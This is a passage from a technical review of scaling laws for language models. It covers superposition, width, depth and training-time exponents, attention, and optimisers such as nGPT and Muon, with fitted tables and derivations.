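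*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse coding to separate features that a network has stored in superposition. It combines this with guarantees from compressed sensing and tests of whether people can interpret the recovered features. The framework supports the view that a hidden vector can contain more information than a simple readout extracts. But researchers use sparse coding to study the network from outside, so decoding its features more accurately does not improve the network's own predictions.

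A language-model head has no step that estimates the active features and subtracts their interference. Earlier layers could do some of this, since each can adjust the vector before the next one reads it. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which layers that compute new features alternate with layers that clean up the errors. The extra layers double the depth, so any saving in width would require a deeper model. The construction also does not show that training would produce such a solution.

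Compressed sensing also needs conditions that a language model may not meet. Even well-spread directions can lose information. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane add up to zero, so when all three features are equally active, the hidden vector is the same as when none are, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Exact recovery assumes that the vector contains only the stored features, but a real model's final vector includes errors from its layers. The head also has to produce a probability for every token, which is a different task from recovering the strengths of a few features, especially when many tokens could plausibly come next.

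Researchers could first test a second readout step in the toy model, which takes little compute. This step would estimate the interference from the features found in the first step, subtract it and read the vector again. Researchers could then measure the loss over the same range of widths. If the exponent stayed near 1, one-step readout would not be the only obstacle to a larger exponent. If the loss fell faster with width, they would have a reason to try a similar readout in a language model.

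## Whether the exponents for depth and training time can be raised

Width accounts for only part of the loss that scaling can remove. Liu adds two more terms, one for depth and one for training time:

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + L0

Here c_m, c_ℓ and c_τ are coefficients, and τ is the training time, meaning the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) summed over all training steps. The width term is the error from overlapping features, the depth term is the error from processing features with a limited number of layers, and the time term is the error from training for a limited time. Even if the width exponent stays at 1, a developer could try to raise the exponents for depth and time.

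Liu argues for each term separately but adds them together mainly because the Chinchilla formula does. A narrow model might train more slowly, for example, and the formula would then need a term that combines width and time. Liu expects such combined terms to matter less as models grow.

### The joint fit

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted this formula to the Chinchilla models, leaving all three exponents free. They used the data points recovered by Besiroglu and colleagues, looked up the width and depth of each model, and dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, which left 203. They replaced τ with the number of training tokens, D, because the two are roughly proportional when a model sees each piece of text once.

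| Term | Fitted exponent | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 |
| Depth | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| Data | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 |

The fitted formula predicted the measured losses with an average error of 0.4%, and was equally accurate on points held out of the fit. Because it separates width from depth, it tests the width exponent better than the earlier fits on width alone.

The depth exponent is much less certain. Wider Chinchilla models also have more layers, so the width and depth terms shrink together and are hard to tell apart. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02, a fifteenth of the standard error in the table. The two measures of uncertainty should roughly agree, so at least one is wrong. The repeated fits may have stopped too close to their starting values.

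The data exponent is more than three standard errors below one-third. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.37 from largely the same points with the two-term Chinchilla formula, so changing the formula shifts the exponent by more than the stated error. The Chinchilla runs also used different learning rates, so D is not exactly proportional to τ.

### Three ways to use layers

Layers might build up abstractions, with early layers handling grammar, for example, and later ones meaning. In the best case, the loss would then fall exponentially with depth. Layers might also act as small steps along a smooth path from the input to the answer, so that more layers give shorter steps and a more accurate path. Or many layers might estimate roughly the same correction with different errors, which partly cancel.

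Averaging over ℓ layers with independent errors makes the loss proportional to 1/ℓ, just as averaging over m neurons makes it proportional to 1/m. If the layers instead follow a smooth path, each layer is a step of length 1/ℓ. Halving the length of a step divides its error by four, so each layer adds an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their total grows as the square root of the number of layers, which gives about √ℓ × 1/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss grows as the square of the total error, so it is proportional to 1/ℓ³. Doubling the depth therefore divides the depth term of the loss by eight on a smooth path, compared with two under averaging.

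To find out how language models use their layers, Liu and colleagues ran about 2 million tokens of web text through the Pythia models and measured how far each layer turned the vector. In the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and each layer in between turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors for the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early.

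These results do not fit the idea that most layers build abstractions. If layers worked that way, easy tokens should finish early and difficult ones late, and a deeper model should keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new stages after them. But in deeper models each middle layer turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Neighbouring layers also changed the vector in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path the directions would be similar. The Qwen2.5 and OPT families behaved in much the same way.

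Liu and colleagues then trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network with 128 layers. When all 128 layers were identical, the vector followed a smooth path, and the depth exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3 at convergence. When each of the 128 layers had its own random weights, the path was not smooth and the exponent stayed near 1.

A language model's exponent is not enough to tell which case applies. Even with 128 identical layers, the exponent stayed near 1 when the outputs were sharply peaked, because the smaller networks then trained too slowly to converge. Language models also learn peaked distributions, and developers stop training them while the loss is still falling. The unrelated directions of neighbouring layers are therefore better evidence for averaging than the exponent is. The distinction matters because, on a smooth path, longer training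 alone could raise the exponent towards 3.

Averaging can happen within separate groups of layers, each with its own job. Liu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model has to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, restored one internal vector at a time and checked how far the correct answer recovered. Two groups of layers mattered, an earlier one that retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later one that picked out the city. If extra layers enlarge such groups without adding new ones, the error within each group still falls as 1/ℓ.

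### Attention as a possible cause of averaging

This does not explain why the layers become so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cause is attention, the part of each layer that selects which tokens to draw on. Standard attention passes its scores through a softmax, so it can put almost all its weight on a few tokens. Linear attention uses the raw scores and cannot fully ignore irrelevant tokens.

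Peng and colleagues trained networks of both kinds to look up labels. Each network received a list of vectors with labels, plus a new vector without one. In the easy task, it had to copy the label of the closest match. One layer of softmax attention was enough for this, while linear attention needed many layers and had a depth exponent that depended on the data. In the simplest version of their theory, this exponent is

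(a + b − 1)/a

where a describes how unevenly the inputs vary across directions and b does the same for the rule that assigns the labels. With a and b both equal to 2, the exponent is 1.5, which is higher than the 1 of averaging. But linear attention is still the worse design here, because softmax attention has no error left for further layers to reduce.

In the harder task, the network had to average the labels of the two closest matches. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss kept falling towards a much lower floor as layers were added, and the loss above that floor was roughly proportional to 1/ℓ for every data distribution tested.

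In this network, each layer makes its own estimate from the same list, and the output is the average of the estimates. If A is the average squared error of one layer's estimate, and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers, the loss is exactly

C + (A − C)/ℓ

Adding layers reduces the errors that differ between layers, because these partly cancel and leave a remainder proportional to 1/ℓ. It does not remove the errors that all the layers share, which are part of C.

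This formula holds for any average, so much of the inverse-depth law comes from the network's design. Peng and colleagues kept the list fixed from layer to layer, so no layer could use another layer's output. They saw similar signs of a 1/ℓ law when they let the layers update the list, as in a standard transformer, but they have no theory for that case. Their explanation is plausible for language models but untested on natural text.

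### Why training slows down

A time exponent of one-third means that halving the time term takes eight times as much training. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu and colleagues derive this exponent for their small model of the language-model head when the target distribution is peaked, with nearly all its probability on a few tokens.

The softmax can give a token a probability near 1 only if its score is far above the others. Let β be the standard deviation of the scores. Training soon turns the rows of the head in roughly the right directions and from then on mainly increases β. Once β is large, the model predicts most inputs well, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from close calls, in which the two best tokens have almost equal scores. Gaps between scores widen in proportion to β, so the share of inputs that are still close calls shrinks as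 1/β, and so does the loss:

L ∝ 1/β

The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with β, is then proportional to 1/β². Training moves β at a speed proportional to the gradient, so

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², which gives β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ 1/τ^(1/3)

To halve the loss, β has to double, but by then the gradient is only a quarter as strong.

The argument holds only if β is large but still far below the value that would reproduce the target distribution. As β approaches that value, the loss should start to fall exponentially. Liu and colleagues estimate that the law begins at a β of about 4.6 and that matching the uncertainty of real text takes a β of at least 6.9, so language seems peaked enough for the law to apply. Liu and Gore fitted four Pythia models with a free time exponent and got values from 0.31 to 0.37.

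*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) derives the same one-third exponent for the loss of a one-layer classifier, while allowing for the noise in each training step. In this model, the rate of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of one-third. Lowering the learning rate during training changes the two exponents in opposite directions. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t after t steps, the exponent for wrong answers rises to 0.42, but the exponent for the loss drops to 0.17.

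Raising the learning rate over time would make τ grow faster than the number of steps. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the loss stopped falling when the learning rate was too high.

A better optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates) might also raise the exponent for training time, because the derivation assumes that training follows the gradient. In the idealised model, the rows already point in the right directions and only their length is wrong, so multiplying them all by one number would complete the training at once. In Pythia, however, the output scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the one-third rate, so something other than the size of those scores must have been improving.

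### The bottleneck inside attention

A transformer has a softmax in every attention head and another at its output. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) built small networks with one softmax in the middle and another at the end. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one of the two softmaxes had to learn a peaked distribution.

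In Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, the output distribution and the distributions of many attention heads in the later layers were peaked. Late in training, however, only the scores in some attention heads were still growing as τ^(1/3). Attention to a few relevant tokens could therefore be what slows training down.

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy the raw output scores of an already trained model, using squared error to take the output softmax out of the training loss. The loss should have converged much faster if that softmax were the only bottleneck, but its last part still fell with an exponent near one-third, and the scores in some attention heads kept growing. Although the test used one small model, it is direct evidence that changing the output alone would not remove the one-third law.

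### Superposition and training speed

Superposition can also change the exponent for training time, at least in small networks. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* compares networks that learn to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed factor. Feature i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α and a factor of 1/i^b, so a larger b makes rare features matter less. Some networks have one dimension per feature, while others compress the features into fewer dimensions along fixed random directions, then read them out with a bias and a ReLU.

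With one dimension per feature, a network learns the features in order of frequency, and the time exponent is

(α + 2b − 1)/α

Without superposition, the exponent for training time is 0.09 at α = 1.1 and b = 0, so halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training. With superposition, the exponent was about 1 for all the values of α and b tested, so halving the loss took only about twice as much training. Random directions mix common features with rare ones, so the network learns them all at similar rates. The results were similar whether the directions were fixed or learned during training.

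The size of the gain depends on the data. At b = 0.5 the formula gives exactly 1 for every α, so the exponent does not improve. The gain is also temporary, because a network in superposition eventually reaches the floor set by its width, while one with a dimension for every feature can keep improving. No one has yet explained why the exponent is 1. A simplified theory without the bias and ReLU explains why features learn at similar rates but does not produce this value.

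These networks were trained on squared error and had no softmax. If both mechanisms operate in a language model, the loss should contain one term proportional to 1/τ and another proportional to 1/τ^(1/3), and the second will dominate late in training. More superposition would then do little to speed up late training, but it would keep rare features from becoming an even slower bottleneck.

### From three exponents to one for compute

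Halving the whole loss above L0 means halving all three terms. Doubling the width halves the width term and takes 4 times as many parameters, because N ≈ 12ℓm². Doubling the number of layers halves the depth term. Together these changes multiply the number of parameters by 8 and halve the size-dependent loss, so that loss is proportional to 1/N^(1/3) as long as width and depth grow in proportion. The exponent of 1/3 is close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

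Halving the time term takes 8 times as much training, and so 8 times as much data if the model sees each text once. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so the total cost rises by a factor of 8 × 8, or 64:

L = c_C/C^(1/6) + L0

The exponent of one-sixth, or 0.167, lies between the 0.15 implied by the original Chinchilla exponents and the 0.18 implied by the refitted ones. Liu and Gore also found that it agreed with losses from Farseer, a separately trained family of models. Width is proportional to depth in all the Farseer models, so their losses cannot be used to test the exponents for width and depth separately.

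### The hypothetical best cases

Liu considers what would happen if new architectures removed the depth term, the time term or both. A fixed depth, a fixed amount of training or both would then be enough for a model of any width. The table shows how much each factor would add to the compute needed to halve the loss above L0.

| Improvement | Width | Depth | Training | Total compute | Loss above L0 |
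|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 2× | 8× | 64× | 1/C^(1/6) |
| Compositional layers | 4× | 1× | 8× | 32× | 1/C^(1/5) |
| Easier output search | 4× | 2× | 1× | 8× | 1/C^(1/3) |
| Both | 4× | 1× | 1× | 4× | 1/C^(1/2) |

Compositional layers would build on one another's results. Liu suggests training models to stop early on easy inputs, so that later layers specialise in difficult ones. The Pythia measurements suggest that ordinary training does not produce this specialisation. Even perfect success would only halve the compute required, from 64 times to 32. A depth exponent of 3 would achieve most of that reduction, lowering the requirement to about 40 times.

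Making the output search easier could help much more. A model might first choose a group of likely tokens and then a token within that group. Liu hopes that each choice would be less peaked, which could make training converge exponentially. But Liu is less confident about this idea because the model still has to search the whole vocabulary.

A rough calculation supports that doubt. Suppose a model divides 50,257 tokens into about 224 groups of 224, and chooses first a group and then a token within it. The uncertainties of these two choices have to add up to that of the original choice, which is at most 1.69 nats. If they are equal, each is about 0.85 nats out of a possible 5.4, or 16%. That is the same percentage as for the original choice, which had 1.69 nats out of a possible 10.8. Splitting the choice in two therefore does not by itself make the distributions less peaked.

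The attention results are a more serious problem for the 8-times case. Training that bypassed the output softmax still had a one-third tail, so attention would have to change as well. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore suggest building more structure into attention so that it can focus less sharply. They also consider that intelligence may require picking out a few relevant things from very many, which would make the slow training unavoidable.

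If both improvements worked, representation would be the only remaining limit, and Liu has no proposal for making it more efficient. Better training or more specialised layers would not add dimensions, and the Welch bound leaves little to gain from better packing. The remaining factor of 4 also depends on how compute grows with width. If compute grew only in proportion to width, halving the width term would take twice as much compute instead of four times, even with a width exponent of 1.

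### Evidence from newer architectures

Liu and Gore expect several newer designs to change the coefficients, especially the one for depth, but not the exponents. These designs include attention-residual networks, in which each layer can vary how much it takes from each earlier layer, and looped transformers, which add depth without adding parameters by running the same block of layers several times.

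Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained looped models that repeated a block up to 8 times, with training budgets that varied about 50-fold. They fitted a Chinchilla formula in which a block repeated r times counts as r^0.46 separate blocks, so four repeats count as about 1.9 blocks. An exponent of 1 would mean that each repeat is worth as much as a new block, and an exponent of 0 would mean that it adds nothing. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four repeats matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with one billion.

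In this fit, looping a fixed number of times lowers the coefficient for a given number of parameters but makes the model less efficient for a given amount of training compute. The formula uses the same size exponent for every number of loops, so the fit cannot show whether looping changes that exponent.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a formula in which a model's effective number of parameters approaches a finite limit as the number of loops grows. If the formula is right, adding more loops cannot keep improving a model of fixed size.

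Peng and colleagues suggest that looping could keep the benefit of averaging with fewer parameters. But in their simplified network, identical layers would make identical errors, which averaging would not cancel. A looped transformer can gain from averaging only if its errors differ from one pass to the next, for example because each pass starts from a different vector.

No published fits seem to include a separate depth exponent for early-exit or attention-residual models. Measuring this exponent would require training such models at many depths and the same width, alongside standard transformers trained on the same data. The depth exponent of standard transformers has an uncertainty of 0.3, so existing data could reveal a rise from 1 to 3 but probably not one from 1 to 1.3.

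## What lowers the coefficient and leaves the exponent alone

Developers can lower the coefficients even if no new design changes an exponent, and Liu and Gore expect near-term progress to come from doing so. Their hypothesis, neural scaling universality, is that the exponents for width, depth and training time come from mechanisms that current language models share. If so, changes to the data, architecture or optimiser would affect only the coefficients c_m, c_ℓ and c_τ.

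A small reduction in the coefficient can save a lot of compute. When the loss above L0 is c_C/C^(1/6), the compute C needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_C^6, so lowering c_C by 11% halves the compute needed.

A method that changes only coefficients should give the same speedup at every scale, while one that raises an exponent should give a speedup that grows with scale. Distinguishing them requires measurements at more than one size.

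### The fits behind the hypothesis

Liu and Gore set the exponents to their predicted values and fitted only the coefficients. As a check, they then let some of the exponents vary.

| Model family | Width exponent | Depth exponent | Size exponent | Time or data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Pythia | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
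| Farseer | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Liu and Gore call these values broadly consistent with the predictions. However, Chinchilla's width exponent is two standard errors below 1, and Farseer's size exponent is more than three standard errors below one-third. Chinchilla's width exponent also depends on which data points are included. This fit left out the ten Chinchilla points with the least training data, while the earlier fit left out 40 points and gave a width exponent of 0.98. For Pythia, the width and depth terms have three fitted constants and rest on only six models, which are too few to test the exponents.

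The coefficients differ between model families. The width coefficient c_m is 539 ± 52 for Pythia and 381 ± 8 for Chinchilla, and the depth coefficient c_ℓ is 7.3 ± 1.1 for Pythia and 3.0 ± 0.2 for Chinchilla. But the families also differ in training text, tokenizer and batch size, so we can't tell from these numbers which design choices matter.

The hypothesis would fail if two transformers trained on the same text had clearly different exponents over a wide range of sizes. However, Liu and Gore expect other sets of exponents to exist, so they could attribute such a result to one of those. A fair test would therefore use models that keep the features their theory relies on: a softmax output, peaked next-token distributions, more features than dimensions, and many similar layers.

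### The best ratio of width to depth

The coefficients determine the best shape for a model. With the number of parameters fixed at N ≈ 12m²ℓ, making a model 1% wider means removing 2% of its layers. The width term c_m/m then falls by 1% and the depth term c_ℓ/ℓ rises by 2%. At the best shape the two changes cancel:

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, so m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

For Chinchilla, this ratio is 381/(2 × 2.98), or about 64, so a model with 32 layers should have a width of about 2,000. The Pythia coefficients give a ratio of 37 ± 7.

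Liu and Gore estimate that, in a model trained with the best balance of size and data, any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the part of the loss above L0 less than 5% higher than it would be at the best ratio. Their rounded coefficients give a slightly narrower range, from about 24 to 157. Making up for a 5% increase still takes about a third more compute.

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) study 30 transformers with up to 7 billion parameters and reach a different conclusion. They recommend increasing width as C^0.34 and depth as C^0.12, where C is compute. With 1,000 times the compute, a model would become about 10 times as wide but only 2.3 times as deep. Liu and Gore's formula keeps the ratio of width to depth constant, so both would grow 3.2-fold. Fahim and Karim also find that adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss, whereas the term c_ℓ/ℓ can only fall as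 layers are added.

Their derivation does not support the two growth rates, because it minimises a loss that depends on width and depth only through the number of parameters. Such a loss cannot determine how to divide the parameters between width and depth. Their larger experiments do not show the trend either. The best ratio was 75 at 1 billion parameters, 61 at 3 billion and 128 at 7 billion, though they tried only two shapes at 7 billion.

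Their measurements are still a problem for Liu and Gore's formula. The table compares seven of their models with the best model of similar size. The predictions use the Chinchilla coefficients.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | m/ℓ | Extra loss, measured | Extra loss, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| 1.1 billion | 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
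| 1.1 billion | 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.073 |
| 3.2 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 3.0 billion | 56 | 2,176 | 39 | 0.066 | −0.003 |
| 3.0 billion | 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 0.162 | 0.023 |
| 6.4 billion | 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 0.119 | −0.004 |

The formula gets the direction right for the shallow models, but most of the deep ones did much worse than it predicts. Fahim and Karim attribute this to weak gradients in the early layers of deep, narrow models. Poor tuning could also explain part of the gap, because they used one learning rate and one random seed throughout. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that the best learning rate for AdamW, the standard optimiser, varied about threefold between transformers with 4 and 512 layers.

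Liu and Gore's formula describes well-trained models, so Fahim and Karim's results may show that deep models are harder to train, not that extra layers are useless. The best ratio also seems to depend on the setting, since Sun and colleagues' best 50-million-parameter byte-level model had a ratio of only 8.

### Encouraging superposition with nGPT

Strong superposition lowers the loss in the toy model, so Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging it in language models so that smaller models could match larger ones. Their examples are nGPT, a transformer whose vectors all have length 1, and optimisers that work without weight decay.

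They expect such methods to change the coefficients but not the exponents. Going from weak to strong superposition can raise the exponent in the toy model, but the language-model heads they measured are already in strong superposition.

In an ordinary transformer, the lengths of vectors can vary. nGPT rescales the rows or columns of its weight matrices to length 1 after every training step, so none of them can shrink to zero. Each block computes a new point on a sphere, and the model moves its internal vector part of the way there, then rescales that vector to length 1.

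In *nGPT*, Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reported that their normalised transformer needed 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard one, depending on sequence length. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) found a smaller gain when it compared normalised and ordinary versions of a mixture-of-experts model at six sizes. At the largest size, the normalised version reached the same loss with about half the training tokens. Loshchilov and Ginsburg had both worked on the original nGPT, so this is not an independent replication.

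| Total parameters | Training tokens | Loss, ordinary | Loss, nGPT | Share of total loss removed | Share of loss above 0.89 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 | 3.4% | 7% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 1.523 | 1.483 | 2.6% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.433 | 1.393 | 2.8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.368 | 1.331 | 2.7% | 8% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.283 | 1.249 | 2.6% | 9% |
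| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.211 | 1.175 | 3.0% | 11% |

nGPT's improvement has no steady trend as a share of the total loss, which includes L0, the part no architecture can remove. If the loss above L0 falls as 1/C^(1/6), the six losses of the ordinary models imply an L0 of about 0.89. On that estimate, nGPT removes 7% of the loss above L0 at the smallest size and 11% at the largest, while a lower coefficient alone would remove the same share at every size.

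This is only weak evidence of a larger exponent. The estimate of L0 assumes an exponent of one-sixth, and the trend depends heavily on the largest model. Training that model also took about two passes through its data, because the data set had only about 500 billion different tokens.

It is also unclear whether superposition produced the gain. Loshchilov and Ginsburg changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the normalisation together, and did not test each change separately. nGPT also multiplies each token's score by a learned scale. This scale has the same effect as the length of a row in an ordinary head, so nGPT can still treat tokens unequally.

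### What weight decay does in a transformer

Liu and colleagues suggest that optimisers without weight decay may do well because they allow more superposition. Weight decay does make the toy model drop rare features. But for most matrices inside a transformer, doubling every number hardly changes the model's output, because normalisation layers rescale the vectors. Shrinking the whole of such a matrix therefore does not erase its features.

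Wen, Dang and colleagues explain why weight decay still matters. Let R be the length of the weights when we treat a whole matrix as one long vector, and let each training step add an update of length ηu, where η is the learning rate. If the updates point in random directions, each one raises R² by η²u². Weight decay of strength λ lowers R² by about 2ηλR² per step. The two effects balance when

R² = ηu²/(2λ)

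At that length, each update turns the weights by an angle of about

ηu/R = √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the angle is 0.014 radians, or about 0.8 degrees. Without weight decay, R would keep growing and the same updates would turn the weights less and less. Weight decay therefore sets how fast the direction of the weights changes.

The Hyperball method controls this angle directly by fixing the length of each matrix and each update. It improves training without weight decay on those matrices, and the explanation does not involve superposition. Hyperball leaves the embedding matrix unchanged and fixes only the total length of each of the other matrices, so individual rows can still shrink.

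Other evidence counts against the idea that ordinary weight decay suppresses useful features. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1 and called a value above zero essential. If weight decay mainly erased useful features, the best value should be close to zero. It might still suppress rare features inside the layers, and checking this would require models that differ in weight decay but whose weights rotate at the same rate.

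Liu and colleagues warn that more superposition could make models harder to interpret and AI harder to make safe. When many features share the same dimensions, a researcher who finds an active neuron cannot easily tell which feature activated it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that two models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning ability or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning.

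### Muon

Muon is an optimiser that many developers have tried in place of AdamW. AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix at a time and makes the update about equally strong in every direction. The model therefore learns faster in directions with weak gradients than it otherwise would.

Jingyuan Liu, Jianlin Su and colleagues (2025) reported that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the training compute. Liu and Gore cite this as an example of a constant speedup with a similar exponent. *Muon* (2025) found almost the same saving, and a slightly larger one in bigger models.

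Wen, Hall and colleagues argue that many claims of a twofold speedup reflect a poorly tuned baseline. Adjusting only the learning rate made a commonly used AdamW baseline twice as fast. When they tuned each optimiser carefully, the speedup of Muon and similar optimisers over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If this trend continued, Muon would have a lower coefficient but a slightly smaller exponent, and AdamW would eventually overtake it.

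The decline may be a tuning problem. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay are adjusted correctly for model size. Under the standard rule, the speedup shrank quickly. Hyperball also raised Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to 20–30%, and the advantage grew with longer training.

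Poor tuning of the baseline can also exaggerate a gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a version of Muon that varies its weight decay during training. Comparisons with an untuned baseline overstated the benefit about tenfold. With a tuned baseline, the benefit was small but grew with model size, though the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token.

Some tests do not measure scaling. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds that Muon reduces compute by a factor of 1.55 and a modified version by a factor of 2.01, but both figures are for a single target loss. The result also depends on whether the optimizers are given equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons of test loss with equal data, but on language AdamW did better with equal training time,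 because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time.

A steady 1.4-times speedup in training tokens would fit the fixed-exponent hypothesis, since it corresponds to a data coefficient about 11% lower. It would not support the proposal to encourage superposition, because in the usual setup Muon trains only the matrices inside the layers, with a weight decay of 0.1, and AdamW still trains the embedding matrix and the language-model head. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) follows this setup.

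### Gains that grow with scale

The change from LSTMs to transformers gives the clearest evidence of a growing gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model at several sizes below 30 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 nats of their estimated L0, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. If this trend continued to the compute used in 2023, the change to transformers would account for most of the progress in algorithms since 2012.

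Newer improvements showed no such growth. Reverting four later changes to the transformer, including its activation function and normalisation, barely affected the exponent. The gap between Adam and plain gradient descent also didn't change noticeably with scale. This pattern fits Liu and Gore's idea of a group of architectures that share exponents. However, an LSTM also has a softmax output and more tokens than dimensions, so if those features fix the exponents for time and width, an LSTM should have the same exponents as a transformer.

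Depth could explain part of the difference. The LSTMs had one layer at every size, while the transformers became deeper as they grew. If a single layer leaves a constant error, the LSTM's loss levels off above L0, which makes its exponent look smaller even when its width and time exponents match the transformers'. The models may also be too small to test the hypothesis. Gundlach and colleagues report a compute exponent of 0.093 for their transformers, well below the predicted one-sixth.

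A gain can also grow with compute without any change in the scaling law, including its exponents. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. The penalty for the wrong balance grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale.

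Optimisers can change the exponent in simpler models. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained networks with fixed random features on data whose patterns weaken at about the rate they consider typical of language. The size exponent was 0.12 ± 0.07 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 ± 0.07 for a simplified AdamW and 0.31 ± 0.03 for a simplified Muon. But plain gradient descent ran for only 2,000 steps at every size, and with enough steps it would reach nearly the same solution as the best method tested, which solves the problem directly. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from unfinished training, not a different limit on what a network of a given size can represent.

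*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) finds a similar difference inside language models. It measures the rank of their representations, roughly the number of dimensions they use. In the lowest of three frequency groups, rank grew with an exponent of at least 0.80 under Muon and at most 0.44 under AdamW, whatever the learning rate. If overlap depends on the dimensions a model actually uses, the optimiser could affect how quickly the loss falls with width. But a higher exponent for rank does not by itself establish a higher exponent for loss, and Muon's measured speedups do not consistently grow with size.

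A small architectural change gives more direct evidence against fixed exponents. Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared two activation functions in nGPT, squared ReLU and SwiGLU, at the same six model sizes. Both require the same number of parameters and arithmetic operations. SwiGLU lowered the validation loss by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.010 in the largest, which used about 175 times as much compute. If SwiGLU had lowered only the coefficient, its advantage should have shrunk by more than half over that range.

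The advantage did not grow steadily: it fell from 0.0095 nats at 2 billion parameters to 0.0069 at 4 billion. Differences this small could also come from random variation or a learning rate that suits one function better at some sizes. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds and separately tuned learning rates would show whether the trend is real.

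## What sparsity changes

Sparsity can mean three things in a language model. Features are sparse when only a few are active in any one input. A model uses its parameters sparsely when each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Weights are sparse when most of the numbers in a matrix are zero. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

The superposition account is about sparse features, because overlapping features interfere with each other only when they appear in the same input. Sparse weights and sparse use of parameters matter to this account only if they change the model's width, the number of features or how the features overlap.

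### Few active features

E is the average number of active features in an input. Liu and colleagues kept E at 1 in most of their toy networks, but in a separate test they raised it in steps to about 7.5. That was the maximum for these networks, which had 1,000 features and a frequency exponent of 1, because the most common feature is then present in every input. The loss rose roughly in proportion to E. The width exponent did not depend on E at any strength of weight decay, and in strong superposition it stayed close to 1.

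Guo and colleagues found a steeper rise with 10,000 equally frequent features. When the network is wide enough to represent them all, the loss per feature is approximately

L ≈ (2/3) × E²/(mn) × ln(n/E)

One factor of E comes from the interference at each output, whose variance is (4/3)E/m, where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature. The best size for the bias is √(2 ln(n/E)) times the typical interference, and the bias lowers the readings of the active features by the same amount. Slightly longer rows partly offset this, leaving a squared error equal to a quarter of the squared bias, or (2/3)(E/m) ln(n/E). The other factor of E is the number of active features that have this error.

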